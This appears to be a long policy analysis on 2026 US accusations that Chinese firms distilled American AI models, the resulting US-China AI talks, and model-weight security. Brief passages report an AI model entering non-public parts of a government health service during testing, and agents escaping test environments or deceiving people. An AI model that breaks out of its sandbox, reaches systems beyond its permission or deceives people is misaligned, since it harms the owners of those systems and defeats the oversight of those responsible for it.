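On 23 April the White House adopted the accusation in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. The science adviser Michael Kratsios told federal agencies that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. He promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences, and explore ways to hold those entities accountable.

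Some press accounts made the charge stronger. "Principally based in China" describes where the copiers are, but Axios called them "China-backed". The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) attributed the campaigns to China itself and described the copiers as breaking into American networks, which distillation does not require. Readers could easily have concluded that the White House had accused the Chinese state of hacking AI laboratories.

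The memorandum came shortly before President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the day after the memorandum appeared, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Within two months, a complaint by three companies about their customers had become a diplomatic matter.

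### The charge against Moonshot AI

In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (learned numbers) that anyone may download. Its results in programming and reasoning attracted wide attention. On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that he presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had been used to train K3. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House account, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

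Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded sarcastically to the US accusation of IP theft. He wrote that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him, along with AI researchers who called the accusation "political" and "reckless".

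Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly out of Fable 5's answers, but they do not rule out a smaller contribution. Developers use distilled answers mostly in the last stages of training, which can be short, and Anthropic had already seen MiniMax switch to a new model within a day. Moonshot could also have copied earlier Claude models for months before Fable 5 appeared, as Anthropic had alleged in February. But Kratsios's charge was specifically about Fable 5, and he left the public no way to judge it.

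### The September advisory

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the American cybersecurity agency) published their joint advisory, which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted "billions of tokens" (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

According to the agencies, DeepSeek collected reasoning and specialised material such as legal answers, while Moonshot concentrated on software engineering and mathematics. Alibaba wanted better programming and customer-service dialogue, and StepFun wanted its Step 4 model to be better at writing code and carrying out tasks autonomously. By mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. The agencies did not allege that any of the six had copied an American model's weights.

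Some items on the agencies' lists are not clearly distillation, or not clearly illicit. The agencies complained that MiniMax had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work. That use may break Anthropic's rules, but it is not copying. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot did not need to evade any restriction to use it.

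The agencies stated their conclusions about the six companies without explaining how they had traced the requests. They published no account records and no comparison between a Chinese model's answers and those of the model it had supposedly copied. They also gave no basis for the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Chinese government might have known about the distillation because it had approved it, because the companies had mentioned it, or because it had read Anthropic's announcement in February, and its responsibility would differ in each case. Intelligence agencies often have good reason to protect their sources, but the public cannot tell whether this judgement depends on an intercepted message or on a general belief that Beijing knows what its large companies do.

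Their claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development goes further than their evidence, which is the scale and sophistication of the copying. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even tens of billions of copied tokens would be less than 1 per cent of the total. A small set of good answers can still matter a great deal late in training, but showing how much they mattered would require testing the model rather than counting tokens.

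The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, saying it left out the cost of the copied data. DeepSeek had stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments. Many commentators ignored this exclusion, but it means the agencies were right that the figure understates what the model cost, whether or not DeepSeek copied anything.

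### The dates for DeepSeek

The advisory contains at least one error. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of those models did not exist when DeepSeek first released V3 and R1, but DeepSeek kept both names for later versions, which explain part of the list.

| Public release | DeepSeek version | American models on the agencies' list |
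|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | |
| January 2025 | R1 | |
| February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 |
| March 2025 | V3 (update) | |
| May 2025 | R1 (update) | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July 2025 | | Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | V3.1 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | V3.2 (experimental) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | |

DeepSeek could have used answers from all of these models in V3.2. It could have used Claude 3.7 in the May update of R1, but not Grok 4, GPT-5 or the two later Claude models, which came out after that update.

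The period that the agencies gave does not fit the release dates of the later models they listed. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek could hardly have been distilling them by the middle of the year. The agencies probably gave the wrong end date or merged several campaigns into one list. They also listed a "GPT-4 Nano", presumably meaning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano.

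The agencies asked readers to trust findings whose evidence they withheld. Mistakes in the claims that anyone can check make those findings harder to trust and give Chinese officials an easy reply, though none of this shows that DeepSeek is innocent.

### How much distillation helps

Experiments outside the dispute suggest that distillation can close a gap in particular skills much more easily than a gap in general ability. In 2023 Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that the models had learned its style and had hardly caught up on tasks that were rare in the copied answers.

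DeepSeek obtained a more impressive result in January 2025 by distilling its own R1 into smaller models. A mid-sized Alibaba model scored 47 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, and 73 per cent when DeepSeek trained it on R1's answers instead. R1 scored 80 per cent. The distillation used about 800,000 examples, far fewer than the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot or MiniMax.

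DeepSeek had R1's full written reasoning, whereas American companies usually hide some or all of their models' reasoning. That explains why both Anthropic and the three agencies complained especially about attempts to recover the hidden reasoning. It also means DeepSeek's result is probably near the upper end of what an outsider could achieve by copying an American model.

The Washington Examiner reported that even Kratsios acknowledged in NSTM-4 that the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals. Just Security, which favours sanctions, conceded that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese developer. Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies time and money in programming and reasoning, where American models were ahead, but it is unlikely to explain most of their progress, because they still needed their own base models.

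The military consequences are even less certain. Anthropic warned that foreign developers could feed distilled abilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, and that the copies would probably lack the original's safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons. Just Security made a similar argument about a "distillation cascade" from companies to the Chinese army. In 2025 journalists found Chinese military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek's models. The tenders show military interest in those models, but not that the army wants an ability DeepSeek took from Claude or GPT. Showing that would require evidence tracing a particular ability from the American model to a weapon or intelligence system, and none is public.

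### The Chinese reply and the word "theft"

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations each time. On 27 July it called them a typical act of "AI hegemony" and complained that American officials were ignoring how close together the Chinese and American models had come out, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). It responded to the September advisory in more detail, with a spokesperson describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson said the United States had politicized a "normal technical and commercial issue" to keep its monopoly on computing power and data.

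The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, because American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The comparison is weak because Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to build on, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 permits distillation, whereas American developers forbid competitors to distil theirs. The ministry did not address the fraudulent user accounts that Anthropic had described, which are harder to defend as common practice than distillation.

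The charge of double standards is stronger on espionage. The CIA publicly defended its broader spying on China the same day the three agencies published their advisory. In December 2024, CNCERT, China's cyber emergency centre, had already said it suspected an American intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from a materials research institute and a large energy and technology company. The next month, Chinese state media reported that attacks on DeepSeek's service had come from American internet addresses. An address does not identify the attacker, and the public evidence for both accusations is no stronger than the evidence for the American claim about what the Chinese government knew.

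Critics of the American position also object to the word "theft". The researchers Shen quotes pointed out that nobody holds copyright in an AI model's output, so copying it does not infringe copyright. On this view, a Chinese company that distils Claude has broken a contract with Anthropic, and Anthropic can close the company's accounts or sue.

The companies and agencies mostly chose their words more carefully than the politicians did. Anthropic wrote of "illicit" extraction that violated its terms of service. Kratsios called the same practice "stealing proprietary US technology", and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a "heist".

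"Breach of contract" is the more accurate term when a customer openly buys access and then trains a competing model on the answers. The term is too mild when a company uses thousands of false accounts to get access after the owner has refused to sell to it, which could amount to fraud. Recovering reasoning that the owner deliberately hides comes closest to stealing a trade secret, but even this differs from what Ding did. He took confidential files that Google had never offered to anyone, while the distillers collected answers from a product on sale.

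Calling distillation "theft" has diplomatic consequences. A government that does so may feel obliged to punish it as theft, and will have no stronger word left if a rival's intelligence service copies a model's weights. Even an unproven belief can shape policy. Qian, a commentator quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, said that such beliefs, "whether fully substantiated or not", were leading Americans to see technological competition with China as a matter of national security.

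### Sanctions, blacklists and defences

The main proposal in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April. As Just Security describes it, the bill would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted abilities from American frontier models and whether their governments had helped. It would require a public list of the attackers, a report to Congress and annual updates for three years. The bill then still needed approval from the full House, the Senate and the president, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill.

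The investigation could be more useful than the penalties because it would have to produce findings about each company. Those findings would fill some of the gaps in the September advisory if the government published enough of its reasoning.

Officials would also decide whether to put the attackers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members cannot buy American technology without a licence. The president could freeze their property but would not have to. Just Security supports this discretion because it would let the government bargain. The government could withhold these penalties if Chinese companies stopped the copying and made commitments that it could check. American companies could do some of the checking by monitoring their own customers' accounts, much as FireEye monitored its customers' networks after the 2015 agreement.

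An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but by June the administration had not listed them because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). In November the Commerce Department did add Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other firms in Southeast Asia. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the department listed them because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, not because of distillation.

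American officials had threatened penalties for distillation since the spring, but the known measures mostly addressed other conduct. The October sanctions were for Ding's theft. That month the government also ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI, which lost those companies customers but did not make copying harder.

Blacklisting would also burden Americans. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers more closely, and a freeze on property would raise hard questions for American firms whose products use Chinese models. Blacklisting might also come too late to contain what the Chinese companies had learned, because once one of them publishes a model with copied abilities, others can build on it without contacting an American company.

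American developers have strengthened their defences. Anthropic reported building systems to detect suspicious patterns of use, checking some types of customers more strictly, and working on ways to make its answers less useful for training a copy. It also shares technical warning signs with other AI companies and with the authorities. Such sharing was still limited in April because companies feared breaking antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. These defences can make distillation harder, but a company cannot fully prevent it while selling answers to millions of people.

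In September, China's Commerce Ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. On 20 October, after the federal ban and the sanctions over Ding, it promised "all necessary measures" but named none, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In the same statement, the ministry urged the United States to make good use of the two countries' official dialogue on AI.

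## US-China talks on AI during the accusations, 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, even as American officials accused Chinese companies of copying American AI. Each meeting produced modest results on AI, but none of them limits what either country may build.

| American accusation or penalty beforehand | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April: White House memorandum on distillation | Beijing, 14 May | Agreement to hold government talks on AI |
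| 22 July: charge against Moonshot AI; 8 September: advisory on six companies | Washington, 24 September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| 19 October: sanctions over the Google theft; 16 November: new chip controls | Shenzhen, 19 November | An understanding, announced by an American official, on humans in military decisions |

### An agreement to talk

The two governments had held only one official dialogue on AI before, in May 2024. It produced no major agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

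Trump arrived in Beijing three weeks after the White House memorandum. The White House announced in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), that the leaders wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that they had also agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

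Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the US side, gave the talks a narrower purpose. He said the two countries would set up a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Such a protocol would address theft by criminals and terrorists but not by governments. Both countries could want it, but it would be hard to reconcile with Chinese developers' common practice of publishing model weights for anyone to download. Bessent later said he expected the talks to cover "both open and closed weight models", Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*.

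Trade negotiators ran the AI talks for both governments. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai called this practical, because the trade teams already met often, and predicted that the talks would lean towards trade questions such as export controls. But the Americans refused to discuss export controls on chips.

### Accusations on the way to Washington

In the same week in July, the administration announced talks with China and accused a Chinese company of theft. On 21 July Reuters reported that the governments would meet in September to discuss the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by the AI race, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). That day Bessent said that Washington did not condone intellectual property theft and was finding evidence that Chinese companies had built their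 models on American ones. The administration accused Moonshot AI on 22 July, and the next day Trump confirmed that he and Xi would discuss AI.

Asia Times expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the September agenda. It also quoted Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist who predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". Chen thought the United States would not compromise on what China wanted most, access to technology and looser export controls, and that Trump was courting Beijing for advantage in the November midterm elections. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing was more hopeful, arguing in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while competing.

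The advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation came out sixteen days before the Washington summit. Reuters wrote that it might complicate relations, in a report carried by Daily Maverick as *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026). Beijing rejected the accusation but did not cancel anything.

On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. The Americans proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Bessent said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency", but he described a means of communication rather than a treaty. Greer said export controls on chips and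 chip-making equipment were not part of the talks. Stanciuc also cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The reported plan did not include distillation.

Li called the talks "not bad". The official Chinese account, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" and did not mention the American proposal.

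### Two texts of the September agreement

After the summit, each government published its own statement of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews quotes both passages on AI, which are nearly identical, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In both, the governments agree to hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in the autumn, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

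The Americans named the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese named it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and that the White House said both leaders had agreed to replace it with "super intelligence". The Chinese text kept "AI" throughout. The Americans also promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese promised it "in November".

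These differences matter little for a forum that only exchanges views, but they would matter more in a treaty. The White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers use the term much more narrowly, so a limit on "SI" could cover either a few future systems or nearly everything AI companies sell.

Neither passage mentions theft, distillation or intellectual property. The American negotiators did not get a public commitment on copying, whatever they had hoped for in July.

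The leaders also differed on how much restraint they wanted. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Xi's position committed him to little, since he proposed no specific limit on Chinese developers. It also suits a country that is behind, because shared restraint would slow the country that is ahead too.

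### What the incident channel lacks

The agreement did not define an AI incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to count as one or what each government would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

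Without answers to those questions, officials could mistake a technical failure for an attack, as Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. His model was the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. In June 2026, during what OpenAI called an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether it was an accident or American espionage.

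A prompt warning from Washington would help only if Beijing believed it. Beijing might not, because an intelligence service caught inside a rival's laboratory could also claim that an AI agent had entered on its own. To tell an accident from espionage, the governments would have to share technical records of the incident, which neither has promised to do.

It is also unclear whether a stolen model would count as an incident. If criminals took the weights of a dangerous model, both governments would have good reason to want an alert. But if the victim suspected the other government, sending an alert would reveal that the victim had noticed the theft.

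On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not list those subjects. Sharing test methods would be the first step towards showing each other how dangerous a model is, but a government can explain its tests without revealing the results.

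It is not clear whether the November exchange took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for it. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. News reports from Shenzhen do not describe a separate session.

### Spying allegations and chip controls before Shenzhen

Shortly before the third meeting, the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, had had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang admitted being unfaithful to his wife and later resigned. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusation "a smear", and nobody has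 proved it in public.

The affair still encouraged members of Congress who wanted stricter export controls on China, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a US licence to supply advanced American AI chips to data-centre customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they could not buy at home.

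The chip rule partly supports Chen's prediction that American policy would harden after the midterms, held earlier that month. But the Nvidia scandal could also explain the rule's timing, and Trump still went to Shenzhen.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump spoke about AI to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC) on 19 November, a few hours before he met Xi. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. Bloomberg reported, via Business Standard, that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency reported that he opposed "globalist regulation" (*Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, 2026). The first wording would mean that he rejected strong rules both at home and abroad, and the second that he rejected only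 international ones. Either way, he opposed the kind of limit that an arms control agreement on AI would need.

Xi again asked for coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump had also called for cooperation, but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

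The day after the meeting, Bessent made the most concrete claim about it. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule is broader, because it would cover a missile battery that picks its own targets, while the second might cover only the launch of a large attack.

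Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. President Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in November 2024, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding may still have some value as a public norm, but an inspector could hardly confirm from outside whether an officer had considered a computer's recommendation or simply pressed a button.

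Bessent insisted the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

### Whether the leaders discussed theft

No public account of the three meetings mentions Trump and Xi discussing distillation or stolen models. Both governments published only short summaries, so the two leaders may have discussed the subject without it being reported. American diplomats had reportedly raised distillation with Beijing in a formal message in April, so the US did not need a summit to make the complaint.

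Officials gave slightly different accounts of whether the leaders discussed the Nvidia case. Bessent said the spying allegations did not come up in the leaders' formal meeting in Shenzhen. But a headline linked by Business Standard that morning, before the meeting, quoted Trump as saying Huang had come up briefly in talks with Xi. Both accounts can be true if the leaders mentioned Huang's resignation in an earlier conversation and did not discuss spying.

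Little besides their timing suggests that Washington used the accusations as leverage. An accusation or a new restriction came shortly before each summit, but no official is known to have offered to drop an accusation in return for a concession, and China did not promise to stop any company from distilling American models. In June, Washington even delayed blacklisting DeepSeek because it wanted good relations with Beijing.

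A simpler explanation is that different parts of the American government had different jobs. The White House science office and the security agencies made most of the accusations, while the Treasury and the trade representative negotiated. Bessent did both in July, but by September he was speaking publicly about shared risks. This let the talks continue without anyone withdrawing an accusation. It could also confuse Chinese officials about what Washington wanted.

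The effect on trust is difficult to measure. Bessent told an American audience in November to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, but he was speaking about the whole relationship. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, warned that distrust could hold back even limited technical exchanges, and suggested starting with non-sensitive information. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe but valued AI for global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Neither Chan nor Kreps singled out theft as the cause. Chen, on the Chinese side, blamed American export controls and election tactics.

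The suspicion went beyond theft. In September, Trump dismissed fears that AI might destroy humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. Chinese officials and state media accused Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for slower development, of "fearmongering" to help the United States. If each government suspects that warnings about AI are a trick to benefit the other, it will be hard to persuade either one to accept mutual restraint, even if nobody steals another model.

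### Why the talks continued

The AI talks of 2026 survived several rounds of accusations, unlike the weapons laboratories' cooperation in the 1990s, partly because they exposed much less information. The negotiators met in a bank's offices, not in each other's laboratories, and agreed to exchange views and warnings, from which a thief would learn almost nothing.

The year's diplomacy does not show whether theft would block a binding agreement, because neither government had to trust the other to comply. Neither agreed to let inspectors into a data centre, declare its chips or stop training a model. If the United States had asked for inspections in September, that month's advisory might have mattered much more. Chinese officials could have called the inspections an attempt to collect evidence against the six companies, and members of Congress could have objected to letting accused thieves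 into American laboratories.

Trade also gave both governments strong reasons to keep talking. Their tariff truce and China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and weapons, were both due to expire on 10 November. The negotiators who discussed AI in New York were also negotiating over trade, so walking out over distillation would have put the trade talks at risk. At their meetings in May and September, Trump and Xi agreed on a framework to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The article also quotes George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, who said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls and that early results on farm trade could build trust.

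Fear of accidents probably helped too. Several AI agents had escaped their test environments or deceived people that summer, and the heads of leading American AI companies were asking for stricter regulation. An incident channel was an easy way to address that concern, and Trump could accept it without restricting American companies.

Trade may keep the AI talks going for some time. The tariff cuts are unfinished, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the trade truce runs out. But analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip controls and the unfinished tariff deal would test the thaw in relations. If the truce collapses, the two governments will have much less reason to continue the AI talks, and the next accusation of theft could do more damage than those of 2026.

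## A stolen frontier model and threats of sabotage

No government or company has publicly reported that a state stole a frontier model's weights. The US-China talks of 2026 continued despite accusations about copied model answers, but they did not have to withstand the known theft of a whole model.

Weights have leaked in other ways. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) noted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and someone posted the weights online within days. In early 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model. Neither leak had any known link to a government.

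Outsiders can also use a model without copying it. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took any weights. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it, which would not have ended the contractors' access if they had held their own copy.

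The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep quiet, and the victim may too, if it wants to watch the thief or avoid alarming investors.

### How well the companies guard their models

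RAND defined five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. The measures are cumulative.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
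| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how high a priority a state places on stealing the model. The most capable countries can each run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but they reserve their best people and methods for a handful of targets. A model that could decide a military competition would probably be one of those targets. In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies. The experts it interviewed disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

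Lisa Thiergart, who works on security standards for AI companies, estimated in the talk *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that this was "well below what you need" against a country like China.

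Anthropic disputed the account, saying that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not verify the story. But Anthropic had already conceded in its August risk report that sophisticated insiders and states using previously unknown software flaws were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and that no other frontier developer could stop them either. The remaining dispute is over how vulnerable the companies are to a determined state.

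Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen's recommendations include cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures would cost AI companies money and slow them down, while much of the benefit would go to the rest of the country. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that this mismatch justifies public funding and government involvement.

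Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* with advice from security staff at several AI companies. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. They want companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

One of their main proposals is to keep the weights in an enclave whose outgoing connection is physically too slow to copy them out quickly. Suppose a model fills three terabytes and the connection can carry one megabyte a second. Even a thief who had taken over every computer inside would need about 35 days of uninterrupted transmission to get the file out, which would give the defenders time to notice. The model's ordinary answers are small enough that they could still pass. The enclave would protect algorithmic secrets much less well because, as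 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a company cannot isolate them as a single file.

Anthropic is moving slowly in this direction. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to finish a major hardening of its systems by July 2027, but it considers it plausible that AI could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The model most worth stealing might therefore exist before the defences meant to protect it are ready.

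In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that security strict enough to keep out a superpower would be self-defeating. They note that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing all these researchers would send talent abroad. The three would settle for security that stops terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders.

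Their objection is a good one against clearing the whole workforce, but weaker against an enclave that only a few people can enter. Such an enclave would not stop every theft, but it could make a theft slower and easier to detect, which would give governments more time to react.

### What the thief can do with it

The thief gets a working model at once. The only other requirements RAND identified are processors to run it and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At half a cent, the training budget would buy nearly 12 trillion words of output. Newer models often reason at length before answering, so a useful result can take far more tokens than it did in 2024. Using a model is still much cheaper than creating one.

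Running many copies of a stolen model is harder. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. A thief with a tenth of the developer's chips could run about 1,000. Those copies could still do an extraordinary amount of research, but the developer would still have its own 10,000, along with the unpublished methods and experimental results it needs to build the next model. The theft would give the thief's country an equally good model for a while, but not the ability to improve it as fast.

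Banerjee suggests that weights might reveal more than this if a company had trained the model on its internal documents. A thief might then get some of the company's research secrets by asking the model. A commenter on his post doubted that this would work, since current models do not reveal how their makers trained them.

A state that steals a model keeps its advantage only until freely available models catch up, unless it can first use the stolen model to make lasting progress. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that speeds up AI research fivefold.

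That makes timing difficult for the thief. If the victim discovers the theft, it will tighten security, so the thief may get only one chance. A model stolen this spring may look ordinary by autumn, but if the thief waits for a better one, the defences may improve first.

The developer may also want to prove that a rival is using its model. According to Banerjee, it could train the model to react to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious public AI service. This would expose a careless company, but not the more likely culprit, an intelligence service that ran the model only on its own machines.

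### The centrifuge designs that Khan took

A stolen technology can spread beyond the country that stole it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company. Urenco enriched uranium for power stations in centrifuges, which can also enrich it for bombs. In 1974 Khan helped translate German documents on one of Urenco's most advanced centrifuges. At the end of 1975 he went home to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts.

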